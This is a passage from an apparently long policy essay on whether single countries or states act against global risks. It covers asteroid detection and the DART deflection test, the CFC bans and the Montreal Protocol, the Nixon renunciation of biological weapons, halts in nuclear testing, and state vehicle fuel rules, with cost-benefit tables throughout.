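The telescope's launch has also been delayed. LASP, the University of Colorado laboratory that will operate the spacecraft, gave a launch date of 2026 in *NEO Surveyor*. According to Space Odyssey Hub's *NEO Surveyor*, a White House budget request then cut the project's funding by about 75%, which moved the launch to 2028, before Congress restored money. NASA has since committed to a development cost of $1.2 billion and a launch no later than June 2028. In May 2026 engineers were assembling and testing the spacecraft for a launch no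 earlier than September 2027, according to NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026), and by late October its sunshade was ready. The telescope's planners expect it to take about a decade to reach the 90% goal, so the United States will probably reach that goal, which was due by 2020, in the late 2030s.

### Testing a deflection

Finding an asteroid helps only if somebody can then move it or evacuate the people in its path. On September 26, 2022, NASA deliberately crashed the DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a 151-meter asteroid that circles a larger one called Didymos. Neither threatened Earth. NASA chose the pair because telescopes on the ground could measure a tiny change in the smaller asteroid's speed by timing its orbit before and after the crash. *NASA's spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA's Hera reveals* (Astronomy Now, 2026) reports that the 580-kilogram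 craft struck at 6.1 kilometers per second and shortened the orbit by about 33 minutes. The orbit had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, and NASA would have counted a change of 73 seconds as a success.

A small push is enough to deflect an asteroid if it comes early. Changing its speed by 2 centimeters per second will put it roughly 6,300 kilometers from its expected position after ten years, about the radius of the Earth. With one year's warning, the push would have to be ten times as strong. The slow search therefore makes deflection harder, because it leaves less time between discovery and impact.

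Nobody knows yet how efficient the DART impact was. The rock that flew off Dimorphos gave the asteroid an extra push, and physicists need to know the asteroid's mass to calculate the size of that push. The European Space Agency (ESA) sent a spacecraft called Hera to measure the mass. According to the Hera Mission website, the launch date was October 7, 2024, and the start date for close observations is November 4, 2026.

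The first detailed images, which ESA released on November 25, show a crater almost as wide as Dimorphos. The asteroid is now tumbling, and hundreds of boulders are moving around the pair. Hera's project scientist, Michael Küppers, told Astronomy Now that something a bit heavier or faster "may have destroyed the asteroid". Wiener's warning that a deflection might turn one asteroid into several dangerous pieces is therefore a practical concern for this method.

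Europeans thought of the experiment first. Until 2007, ESA studied a mission in which one spacecraft would hit an asteroid while another watched, and this concept eventually became DART and Hera. In 2016 ESA's member governments declined to fund an earlier version of Hera that would have been at Dimorphos to observe the impact. They approved Hera in 2019, so Europe did pay its share, but the spacecraft arrived four years after the impact.

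China is planning its own test. *China plans to hit an asteroid with a Mach 26 projectile* (Ling, 2026) reported that the impactor would strike at more than 9 kilometers per second in 2029 or 2030, when the target passes within about 7 million kilometers of the Earth. *China eyes first kinetic impact test for asteroid defense* (Sun, 2026) identified a possible target, 2015 XF261, an asteroid about 30 meters across. An observer craft would arrive months before the impactor. Sun's source said the project was still at the stage of simulation and feasibility study, so the date may slip.

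Chinese scientists want to change the asteroid's path around the Sun, which DART did not set out to do, and perhaps break the asteroid up. Their target is 30 meters across and would be much easier to move than Dimorphos, with less than a hundredth of its mass if both have the same density. The plan gives some support to Lerner's view that nations compete for glory, and a second country able to deflect asteroids would provide the redundancy he values.

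### What the search was worth to Americans alone

The astronomers Clark Chapman and David Morrison estimated in 1994 that an asteroid or comet about 2 kilometers across had a 1-in-10,000 chance of hitting Earth each century. They thought such an impact could kill more than a quarter of humanity, mainly because dust would block sunlight and harvests would fail worldwide. The yearly chance is one in a million, and a quarter of the American population is about 85 million people, so the expected loss is 85 American lives a year. If each life is valued at 10 million dollars, removing the danger would be worth 850 million dollars a year to the United States alone.

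NASA was spending about 4 million dollars a year on the search at the time. The search could not remove the danger by itself, because someone would still have to deflect an object with more than 2,000 times the mass of Dimorphos, and some comets would appear too late for anyone to act. Even if the search had only a one-in-twenty chance of preventing the disaster, it would have been worth about 42 million dollars a year to Americans, ten times what it cost.

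The result is very different for the remaining asteroids. In 2010, when astronomers had already found most of the large ones, the National Research Council estimated that asteroids would kill an average of 91 people a year worldwide. Nearly all years would have no deaths, but a very rare one would have a great many.

| | Objects of about 2 km, before the search | Objects of all sizes still undiscovered in 2010 |
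|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year, world | 2,050 | 91 |
| Expected deaths per year, United States | 85 | about 4 |
| Value to the world of removing the danger | $20.5 billion a year | $910 million a year |
| Value to the United States | $850 million a year | $37 million a year |
| Cost of the search | about $4 million a year | $1.2 billion to develop NEO Surveyor |

Even if NEO Surveyor removed all the remaining danger at once, the value of the American lives saved would take more than 30 years to cover its development cost. Counting lives saved worldwide, it would take about 16 months. The telescope therefore falls roughly in the range where Barrett expects trouble, because it is a bargain for humanity but a doubtful purchase for any one country. The calculation leaves out property damage, which could be very large if an asteroid hit an industrial region, and assumes that Americans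 face only an average risk. Both choices probably understate the case for the United States to pay.

### Germany's 0.07%

Lerner supports his claim that countries don't face a common danger with arithmetic about asteroids. The Earth's surface covers 197 million square miles and Germany covers 138,000, so an asteroid that hits the Earth has about a 0.07% chance of landing on Germany. It is far more likely to land in the Pacific, which covers about a third of the planet.

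The arithmetic is correct, but it covers only asteroids that land in Germany, and one that lands outside can still kill Germans. If an asteroid destroys everything within 50 kilometers, the chance that the destruction reaches German soil is about 0.09%, treating Germany as a circle. If it destroys everything within 300 kilometers, the chance is about 0.25%. Both chances are still small, which supports Lerner's point for asteroids that do only regional damage.

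About 70% of impacts would be in water, where the danger is a tsunami. Lerner acknowledges this and cites a study that ranked China, Indonesia, India, Japan and the United States among the countries most at risk. Germany has a short coastline on shallow seas, so tsunamis add little to its risk, but they add a great deal to Indonesia's. This again supports the view that countries have different stakes.

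The argument fails for the largest objects. If dust from a 2-kilometer asteroid ruined harvests everywhere, Germans would hardly care where the asteroid had landed. By Chapman and Morrison's figures, Germany's expected loss would be about 21 lives a year, valued at $210 million. Germany, too, could have paid for NASA's early search alone and expected benefits well above the cost, even if the search had only a one-in-twenty chance of preventing the disaster. In a footnote, Lerner quotes the astronomer William Napier, who wrote that even objects smaller than a kilometer might cause "possible short-lived climatic cooling".

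### The international groups and asteroid 2024 YR4

The United Nations set up two bodies for asteroid defense in 2014. Observatories and research centers share their observations through the International Asteroid Warning Network, which warns governments when an object larger than about 10 meters has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. Space agencies compare ways of deflecting an asteroid through the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, which begins planning when an object larger than about 50 meters has more than a 1% chance of hitting within the next 50 years. Neither body owns telescopes or spacecraft or can order a member to launch a spacecraft.

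The asteroid warning network and the mission planning group faced their first serious case after a NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024. The asteroid was between 40 and 90 meters across, and astronomers calculated that it might hit the Earth on December 22, 2032. In late January 2025 the estimated probability of impact passed 1%, and the warning network issued a formal notice. The planning group met in Vienna soon afterward and decided to wait for better observations before recommending a mission. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on February 18, the highest ever for an asteroid of that size. Within a week it had fallen below 0.01%.

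When an asteroid is going to miss, astronomers expect the estimated chance of impact to rise and then fall. Early observations leave a long line of places where the asteroid could be on the date in question. Suppose the line is a million kilometers long and the Earth, which is 12,700 kilometers wide, lies somewhere on it. If every point is equally likely, the chance of a hit is about 1.3%. New observations might shorten the line to 400,000 kilometers, and if the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%. Once the line no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing.

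The warning system worked well. ESA calculated the probability separately and reached a similar peak of 2.8%, so governments did not have to rely on NASA's estimate alone. But the network needed a telescope that the United States had paid for. Lerner wrote that few people would think it prudent to entrust the UN committee on outer space with diverting an asteroid. The planning group has no power to divert one either, and a deflection would have depended on whether a national space agency, or a regional one such as ESA, volunteered.

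It is not clear that any country would have paid to deflect the asteroid. The possible impact points ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic and Africa to South Asia. Apart from India, the countries on that path had little or no ability to launch a deflection mission, and the United States was not on it. An asteroid of this size causes only local destruction, so counting only domestic benefits, the United States would have had almost no reason to pay. A deflection might also have moved the danger from one country to another, and no existing body has clear authority to approve that.

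### Free riding or neglect

Neglect explains the early delay in the American search better than free riding does. No other country was running a comparable search, and American officials had no reason to expect one to start. A country acting only in its own interest would also have spent much more than 4 million dollars a year on the large asteroids. Money and attention grew after visible events, such as the comet that hit Jupiter and the explosion over Chelyabinsk in 2013, although the budget had already begun to rise before then. In 2005 Congress set a deadline without providing the money to meet it, and hardly any voters noticed when the deadline passed. That weakens Lerner's claim that accountability to voters makes national governments act decisively.

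Free riding better explains the behavior of other rich countries. Once NASA was searching, a German search would have found mostly the same asteroids, so Germany could benefit without paying. Free riding may also explain part of the American delay after 2005. Finding the smaller asteroids was worth much less to Americans than to the world, and a government that counted only the benefits to its own citizens would have been in no hurry to spend 1.2 billion dollars on it. The United States is now paying for the telescope anyway, perhaps for science or prestige, or out of some concern for people elsewhere. Other countries could reasonably have shared the cost, but neither UN body collects money.

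One country was enough to start the search for dangerous asteroids and to find most of those that threaten everyone. The slow progress has probably done no harm so far, because asteroids of 140 meters or more hit the Earth only about once in 20,000 years. The chance of such an impact during a 17-year delay is less than one in a thousand. For a danger with a 2% chance of happening each year, the chance over the same 17 years would be about 29%.

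## Does a first mover draw others in? The evidence from ozone

Unlike finding most of the dangerous asteroids, saving the ozone layer was more than one country could do alone, because the damage depended on the world's total emissions of a few industrial gases. Early action by one government could solve the problem only if others followed. Every country eventually joined the ozone treaty, so the case is a good test of whether a first mover draws others in.

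### A company, a state and a nation move early

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers adopted for refrigerators because the alternatives were flammable or poisonous. Later their largest use was in aerosol sprays such as deodorant and hair spray. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone through a chain of reactions. Scientists had linked ozone loss to skin cancer only three years earlier, and nobody had yet measured any damage. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the law professor Cass Sunstein, describes the industry's campaign against the theory. An executive at DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that it was "purely speculative".

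American consumers reacted before any government did. Sunstein reports that they soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. He thinks this was because skin cancer is easy to picture and giving up spray cans is no hardship. According to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), fluorocarbon emissions from sprays fell 41% before the national ban began, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977.

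The next to act was SC Johnson, the fifth-largest American maker of aerosol sprays, which announced on June 17, 1975, that it had stopped using CFCs. SC Johnson's *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols* recounts that the firm left the spray business in several countries where it had no substitute ready, and gave up a market-leading antiperspirant in Britain. It also reports that switching to cheaper propane and isobutane saved the firm millions of dollars. This is corporate publicity, but federal figures support the point about cost. In 1977 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) reported that sprays without CFCs typically sold for 8 to 19 cents less.

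Oregon passed the first state ban in the same month, according to the New Jersey Institute of Technology's chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*. The law banned the sale of CFC sprays in the state after March 1, 1977, except for medical purposes (Oregon Revised Statutes, *Prohibition on sale or promotion; exemption for medical use*, 2021). The legislature's findings are mostly about "life on earth" (Oregon Revised Statutes, *Public Health and Safety § 468A.650*, 2023). Legislators warned that if production kept growing by 10% a year, the world would lose 13% of its ozone by 2014. Their only local reason was that inhaling aerosol sprays was dangerous in itself.

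The federal government took longer. In June 1975 a task force put off a decision until the National Academy of Sciences reported. In September 1976 the Academy confirmed the theory but advised the government to wait before regulating. Federal agencies proposed a phaseout the following month anyway, and issued the order in March 1978. Companies had to stop making CFCs for most sprays on October 15, 1978, stop filling cans with them two months later, and stop shipping the cans between states by April 1979. The CPSC estimated that sprays produced about 60% of American CFC emissions. The EPA estimated that the aerosol industry would lose $169 million to $267 million a year for four years, while consumers would save $58 million to $240 million a year.

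Historians usually date Sweden's ban to January 1978, two months before the American order, but the ban took effect later. EPA expected Sweden to start removing CFCs from sprays only at the end of June 1979. Canada had persuaded its industry to cut back voluntarily and was drafting rules, while the Netherlands required only a label.

### Did Oregon cause anything?

Oregon acted before any other American government, but it probably changed little elsewhere. It had about 1% of the country's population, so if its residents used sprays at the national rate, they released about 5 million of the 511 million pounds released nationwide in 1973. Eliminating all of that would account for less than 3% of the national decline by 1977, and the ban was in force for only the last ten months of that period.

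The California effect cannot explain the rest, because Oregon's market was too small and firms didn't need that push when the CFC-free can was cheaper. The federal agencies proposed a federal ban before Oregon's took effect, and they cited the Academy's report as the reason. Spray makers may have feared a different rule in every state, as carmakers had in the 1960s, and so resisted a federal rule less. That would have been a real influence on the federal ban, but the agencies don't mention it in their announcements.

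The simplest explanation is that everyone was responding to the same news. Molina and Rowland's theory frightened consumers, and SC Johnson, Oregon and then the federal government responded to both the theory and the fear. Acting first doesn't make a government the cause of what follows. Oregon's law does show that a small state will sometimes act against a worldwide danger it has almost no prospect of reducing, at least when acting costs almost nothing.

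### Nine years without Europe

The American example did not persuade the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, which rejected similar rules. Its members adopted voluntary codes instead, and industry warned that regulation could eliminate tens of thousands of jobs. The public showed much less interest in ozone outside the United States. Britain resisted most strongly. It earned foreign currency by exporting CFCs, and its government listened to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest producers.

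Europe then overtook the United States as the leading source of CFC emissions. Most of this change could have come from the American cuts alone, without leakage. Suppose the world emitted 100 units, 50 of them from the United States, including 30 from American sprays. Sunstein reports that American aerosol production fell by nearly 95% after the ban. A cut of that size would remove about 28 units and leave the United States with about 22 of the remaining 72, or 30%. Europe could take the lead without emitting any more than before. To prove leakage, one would have to show that European factories made more CFCs because American ones made fewer, and Sunstein describes only a change in shares. The delay still did harm, because some CFCs stay in the atmosphere for a century or more.

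The American government also lost its enthusiasm for regulating CFCs. In 1980 the EPA announced plans to freeze all CFC production, but little happened after Ronald Reagan won the presidency that year. In 1982 American delegates to the international talks said that if they had known in 1977 what they now knew, they would not have banned the sprays.

The United States changed its position in 1983 and asked other countries to ban CFCs in sprays. Such a ban would have cost Americans almost nothing, since their own was already in force. Europeans refused, and the talks were deadlocked through 1984. When American officials began to warn in 1985 that ozone might suddenly collapse, European leaders accused them of "scare-mongering".

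In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% between 1957 and 1984. The affected area, soon known as the ozone hole, grew to the size of the United States. In 1986 DuPont endorsed an international freeze on emissions, and in 1987 the US Senate voted 80 to 2 to press for the virtual elimination of ozone-destroying chemicals. More than sixty countries met in Montreal that September. The Americans had proposed a 95% cut and the Europeans a freeze. The Montreal Protocol required a 50% cut by 1998.

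According to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993), the United States and 22 other countries signed that month. In June 1990 the members agreed in London to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. Sunstein notes that Europeans supported the London phaseout, partly because ICI now saw a market for substitutes. Congress also amended the Clean Air Act in 1990 and set stricter interim limits than the treaty's.

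Europe therefore resisted for nine years after the American order and began to change its position only after the ozone hole appeared. The effect of a first mover's example is hard to separate from the effect of new evidence when both support the same action, but from 1978 to 1985 Europe had only the American example and did not follow it.

### What acting alone was worth to the United States

Before the Montreal meeting, American officials compared the costs and benefits of a treaty for the United States. Sunstein takes the figures below, in billions of 1985 dollars, from EPA estimates that Barrett reproduced in *Environment and Statecraft*. The lower rows show the share of the ozone layer that the world would lose.

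| | No controls | All countries follow the Protocol | United States follows it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | – | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | – | 3,554 | 1,352 |
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 1.9% | 10.4% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 1.2% | 49% |

Acting alone would have brought Americans benefits worth about 65 times the cost, which easily met Barrett's condition for unilateral action. Sunstein concludes that the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each country does best by doing nothing.

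That conclusion also depends on a case the table leaves out, in which every other country cuts and the United States does not. The United States would have gained by free riding only if its own cuts had then been worth less than $21 billion to Americans, about 98% less than they were worth when nobody else acted. That is very unlikely, because Americans used so much of the world's CFCs.

If the United States had acted alone, the world would still have lost 49% of the ozone layer by 2100, instead of 50% with no action, because other countries, especially poorer ones, would have used more and more CFCs. Americans would have gained mainly because the loss would have been slower in the meantime. If every country joined, Americans would gain another $2,202 billion at no extra cost to themselves, which is why the United States pressed so hard for a treaty even though it would have gained by acting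 alone.

The size of these numbers is somewhat suspect. Sunstein also gives worldwide estimates, based on a 1997 Canadian study, of about $1,130 billion in benefits and $235 billion in costs between 1987 and 2060. EPA's estimate of the benefit to the United States alone is three times that worldwide benefit. Much of the difference must come from the period covered. EPA projected more than five million American skin cancer deaths by 2165 and gave deaths in the distant future more weight than most economists would.

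By a rough calculation, acting alone would probably still have paid for the United States over the shorter period, but at a ratio far below 65 to 1. By 2050, American action alone would have prevented about 38% of the ozone loss that the Protocol would have prevented. Taking 38% of $1,130 billion gives about $430 billion in benefits for the world, and the United States would have needed about 5% of that to recover its $21 billion. It had about 5% of the world's people, and probably a much larger share of the skin cancers, which mainly affect people with light skin.

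### Whether the numbers decided American policy

In *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, the sociologist Reiner Grundmann (2012) rejected Sunstein's account of why the United States acted, which appeared in a newspaper article presenting Reagan as an environmental hero who followed cost-benefit analysis. In Grundmann's view, the treaty came about despite Reagan's long resistance. A coalition of atmospheric scientists and officials from agencies including EPA, NASA and the State Department prevailed over the White House. American CFC producers wanted their European competitors to face the same rules. The Europeans gave way after German voters elected Greens to parliament for the first time and the British government was outmaneuvered within the European Community.

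Both sides rely on *Ozone Diplomacy* by Richard Benedick, a senior participant in the talks. Grundmann takes his account of the coalition from it, while Sunstein quotes it for the opposite emphasis. In 1987 the White House budget office opposed strict controls and the EPA favored them, and Benedick called a cost-benefit study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers "a major break". The study found that the monetary value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls, even using industry's own cost estimate.

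These accounts are compatible. The coalition wanted a strict treaty for its own reasons, and the study helped it win an argument inside a divided administration. But the study cannot be why anybody moved first, because it came nine years after the federal ban and twelve after Oregon's. Congress, the agencies and Oregon acted on a theory and public alarm. This fits Wiener's account of neglect, in which governments ignore a danger until something makes it vivid, regardless of the expected harm.

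### How the American move may have helped

The American ban gave domestic companies a reason to want a treaty. Grundmann and Sunstein disagree about much else, but both think American producers preferred a treaty that also bound their rivals. In 1977 Congress had given the EPA power to regulate any substance that might damage the ozone layer, so American firms faced a threat of further rules that European firms did not face. American firms had also lost most of the spray market already, which left them less to lose from a treaty. DuPont warned that an agreement had to be as broad as possible, or production would move to countries outside it. German carmakers had similarly pressed for European rules after adapting to California's.

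It is less certain that the United States drew other countries in by developing substitutes. Propane could already replace CFCs in sprays, but replacing them in refrigerators and air conditioners, which the 1978 ban did not cover, was harder. Sunstein argues that public concern and regulation gave American producers an earlier start on those substitutes. By 1986 they had made significant progress, and the European Community suspected that they had secretly developed replacements and wanted a treaty to create customers for them. Sunstein thinks the producers probably did see a commercial advantage, but he notes that it remains unclear why the industry changed its mind. Bad publicity and thin profits on CFCs may have been enough.

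Poorer countries joined because they were given extra time and money, and other countries' example had little to do with it. China and India pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used more than 90% of the CFCs. The Protocol therefore let developing countries increase their use up to a limit for ten years, after which they had to halve it over the next ten. Members also created a fund to help them pay for the change, which started with about $400 million. That was about 0.02% of the $2,202 billion that EPA expected Americans to gain from other countries' cuts, so the United States would have profited even if it had paid for the whole fund. Members still finance the fund, and in November 2026 they approved another $695 million, as reported in EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

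The treaty's trade restrictions gave countries a further reason to join, through the mechanism Barrett described. No single government could have imposed them with the same effect, because a threat to stop trading is persuasive only when many large economies make it together.

On this evidence, the American ban did not lead other governments to copy it, but it helped make the United States a rich and determined supporter of a treaty, with companies that stood to gain. The treaty then brought in most of the world through measures that a national example could not provide. This is encouraging for early action by a large country with major producers of the dangerous product, but it is much weaker evidence about early action by a place like Oregon.

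### Why climate change went differently

Sunstein tests his explanation against the Kyoto Protocol, which bound only rich countries. He uses estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, in billions of 1990 dollars.

| | All members comply with Kyoto | United States complies alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | 12 | 0 |
| Costs to the United States | 325 | 325 |
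| Net benefits | −313 | −325 |

The United States would have gained no measurable benefit from complying with the Kyoto Protocol alone, and Americans would have been worse off even if every country had complied. The treaty would have reduced warming by only about 0.03°C by 2100, because it placed no limits on China, India and other developing countries and asked rich ones for only small cuts. Worldwide, it would have cost at least $217 billion and brought $96 billion in benefits. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that harmed the American economy or exempted developing countries.

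On Kyoto, Europe favored limits and the United States opposed them, the reverse of their positions on ozone. Sunstein doubts that Europeans had become more generous. Germany promised an 8% cut when the collapse of East German industry had already reduced its emissions by 10%, and Russia's limit was far above its emissions at the time. Kyoto also contained no trade penalties. By 2003 most of the fifteen western European countries were emitting well above their targets, although these were not due until 2008 at the earliest.

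In *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* (2008), Daniel Magraw disputes this explanation, drawing on his experience as a government official from 1992 to 2001. He recalls no commonly accepted cost-benefit analysis that shaped policy on Kyoto. He attributes that policy to hostility to regulation and international law, ties to the oil and coal industries, and partisan conflict. When a member of his staff asked President George W. Bush in 2001 why he would not sign, Bush answered that it wouldn't be "cool". Magraw also considers the estimates too speculative to mean anything. Sunstein had conceded that few senators consulted such figures, and claimed only that a rough sense of high costs and low benefits guided them, which is harder to confirm or refute.

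Magraw points out that developing countries refused to accept limits until rich countries had shown that they would cut their own emissions. If an American cut could have led them to accept limits, its value was greater than the zero in the table, which assumes that nobody responds. Sunstein allows for this possibility and calls it a gamble. The ozone case gives it only limited support, because developing countries received money and extra time as well as an American example, and because replacing fossil fuels is much harder than replacing the gas in spray cans.

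In *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2008), Peter Orszag, then director of the Congressional Budget Office, and Terry Dinan, its adviser on climate, agree with Sunstein that perceived national gains matter. But they raise a problem that affects every worldwide tail risk. Nordhaus and Boyer had reduced the possibility of a climate catastrophe to a single probability of losing 25% of world income, then counted the average loss as if it were certain. Orszag and Dinan think a government should treat emission cuts partly as insurance, as a household pays more for fire insurance than its average loss from fires. They add that a very large disaster would spread beyond the countries it hit first. A calculation of this kind might have made early action look worthwhile for the United States, though they put no number on it.

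Neither response challenges the ozone figures.

### Recovery and the next generation of gases

The treaty has worked, though the ozone layer will take most of this century to recover. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) helps to produce a scientific assessment of ozone every four years. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) from NOAA, the American government's ocean and atmosphere agency.

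The ozone hole's size in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of records, which NOAA (2026) attributed to unusually strong winds around the South Pole. It would have been one to two million square miles larger if atmospheric levels of ozone-depleting chemicals were still as high as in 2000.

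Part of the remaining problem is that the treaty does not limit chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that these emissions are slowing the repair. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that these emissions and debris from spacecraft could delay recovery by up to ten years.

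The substitutes also created a new worldwide problem, because hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many uses, do not deplete ozone but are very powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the treaty's members agreed in Kigali, the capital of Rwanda, to reduce HFCs in stages. By WMO's count, 164 parties have ratified this Kigali Amendment. The 2022 assessment, cited in the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), estimated that the amendment would prevent between 0.3 and 0.5°C of warming by 2100. According to the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), almost all members have met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

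In the United States, unusually, the international agreement came before the state laws. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA could not use its powers to protect the ozone layer to make companies that had already switched to HFCs replace them. California wrote the blocked federal limits into state law in 2018, and Washington, Vermont and other states adopted similar rules. In December 2020 Congress ordered an 85% cut in HFCs over about fifteen years, with support from makers of cooling equipment and newer refrigerants. The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in 2022.

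The case for state influence is stronger here than it was for Oregon in the 1970s. Several states, including one with a very large market, had acted, and the industry faced a growing number of separate rules before Congress replaced the missing federal one. But manufacturers also had new refrigerants to sell, and a treaty was already changing their markets abroad, so they might well have asked for a federal law without any push from the states.

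## Other unilateral moves that were copied, ignored or cancelled out

The American ban on CFC sprays did not persuade Europe, but one case isn't enough to tell whether first movers usually fail. Governments have also given up weapons, tightened car standards and subsidized solar panels before others did. Economists have studied first movers in computer models and laboratory games.

### Biological weapons

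On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking any other country to do so first. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) said that they had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. The written order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (Office of the Historian, 1969), covered both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons, confined American work to defense, and asked the military how to dispose of its stocks. It allowed research into offensive methods where defense required it, and it kept chemical weapons for retaliation.

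The United States gave up little by ending its biological weapons program, because it could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had urged the government to renounce biological weapons, argued that a nuclear power had nothing to gain from pioneering a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy. Ending the program also removed its risk of accidents. The decision was probably worth making even if no other country followed, which is Barrett's condition for unilateral action.

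Nixon hoped "that other nations will follow suit", and in diplomacy they did. Britain had presented a draft treaty in August 1969, but only Canada had supported it before Nixon did. The Soviet Union had insisted on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons, but in March 1971 it accepted one on biological weapons alone. The signing ceremony for the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making and stockpiling the weapons, took place on April 10, 1972 (Nixon Library, 2023). The US Senate did not approve it until December 1974.

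The Soviet Union broke the treaty it had signed. Soon after signing, its leaders set up Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian drug maker, and expanded a secret weapons program that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement.

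The convention had no inspections that could have shown Soviet leaders that Nixon was telling the truth, or exposed their own program. Even if they had believed him, they might have continued it, since a secret arsenal is more useful when the rival has none.

The American renunciation reduced the danger even though the Soviet Union did not follow the example. If each country's program had the same small chance of accidentally releasing a contagious agent, ending one program roughly halved the combined risk.

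### Nuclear tests

On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the United States was about to begin one. The Americans and British went ahead with theirs, and the Soviet Union resumed in September. By then President Eisenhower had offered to stop for a year once talks on a permanent ban began. The talks opened on October 31, and after two more Soviet explosions in early November, all three countries stopped testing.

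The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed nothing, yet their pause in nuclear testing lasted nearly three years. France, which had not joined it, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961, and set off more than 50 explosions in about two months, including the largest ever, at roughly 50 megatons. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet scientists must have started during the pause. The United States resumed two weeks later, underground. The pause had greatly reduced fallout for a few years but produced no lasting agreement.

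On June 10, 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did the same. The United States gave up little by promising this, because American scientists had finished a series of atmospheric tests the previous autumn and could continue testing underground, and a Soviet test would have ended the commitment. Negotiators completed a treaty in July, and the American, Soviet and British governments signed it on August 5.

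The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. For years the talks had stuck on how many inspections would be needed to tell underground tests from earthquakes, so the negotiators left underground tests out. An explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that other countries can detect from far away, so that part of the ban needed no inspectors. France and China refused to sign and continued testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

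Kennedy's announcement probably hastened an agreement that both sides already wanted. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier, and the public was alarmed about fallout. Without that shared interest, the United States did not copy a later Soviet halt. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet tests in August 1985 and extended the halt several times, but the Reagan administration wanted to develop new weapons and kept testing. The Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

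### How a national average can cancel a state's rule

When one state restricts something, a rule set by a higher level of government can let other states do more of it. Fourteen American states, led by California, planned to limit greenhouse gas emissions per mile from new cars, starting in 2009. A federal rule already required each carmaker's new cars to meet a minimum average fuel economy nationwide. Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem (2009), in *Unintended Consequences from Nested State & Federal Regulations*, simulated how the state and federal rules would interact.

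Suppose a carmaker sells a million cars a year, and the national rule allows an average of 4 gallons per 100 miles. It wants to sell more large cars, which are more profitable, but the national rule prevents it. Then states that account for 40% of its sales require an average of 3.5 gallons.

| | Cars sold | Gallons per 100 miles before | Gallons per 100 miles after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict states | 400,000 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
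| Other states | 600,000 | 4.0 | 4.33 |
| National average | 1,000,000 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The carmaker sells smaller cars in the strict states, which brings its national average below 4. It can then sell larger cars in the other states until the average is back at 4. The country burns as much gasoline as before, despite the strict states' rules.

The real loss would be smaller, because some carmakers already did better than the national rule required and had no unmet demand for large cars. In the first year of their simulation, Goulder and colleagues found that new cars in the strict states would use 126.9 million fewer gallons of fuel, while new cars elsewhere would use 90.5 million more. Used cars would add another 10.9 million, because higher prices for new cars lead people to keep old ones longer. About 80% of the saving would be lost, leaving 25.5 million gallons. The loss would stay above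 70% through 2020.

The strict states would push carmakers to invent cheaper ways to save fuel, which would improve cars everywhere but hardly help as long as the national average is binding. A company that makes its small cars more efficient can then sell more large ones.

The results improve quickly as more states join. The next table gives the simulated savings from 2009 to 2020 for regions of different sizes.

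| Share of the national car market | Gallons saved nationwide | Cost per gallon saved |
|---|---|---|
| 11% (California alone) | 0.8 billion | $9.67 |
| 41.5% (the states expected to join) | 4.0 billion | $7.77 |
| 70% | 11.7 billion | $4.86 |
| 100% | 27.4 billion | $2.99 |

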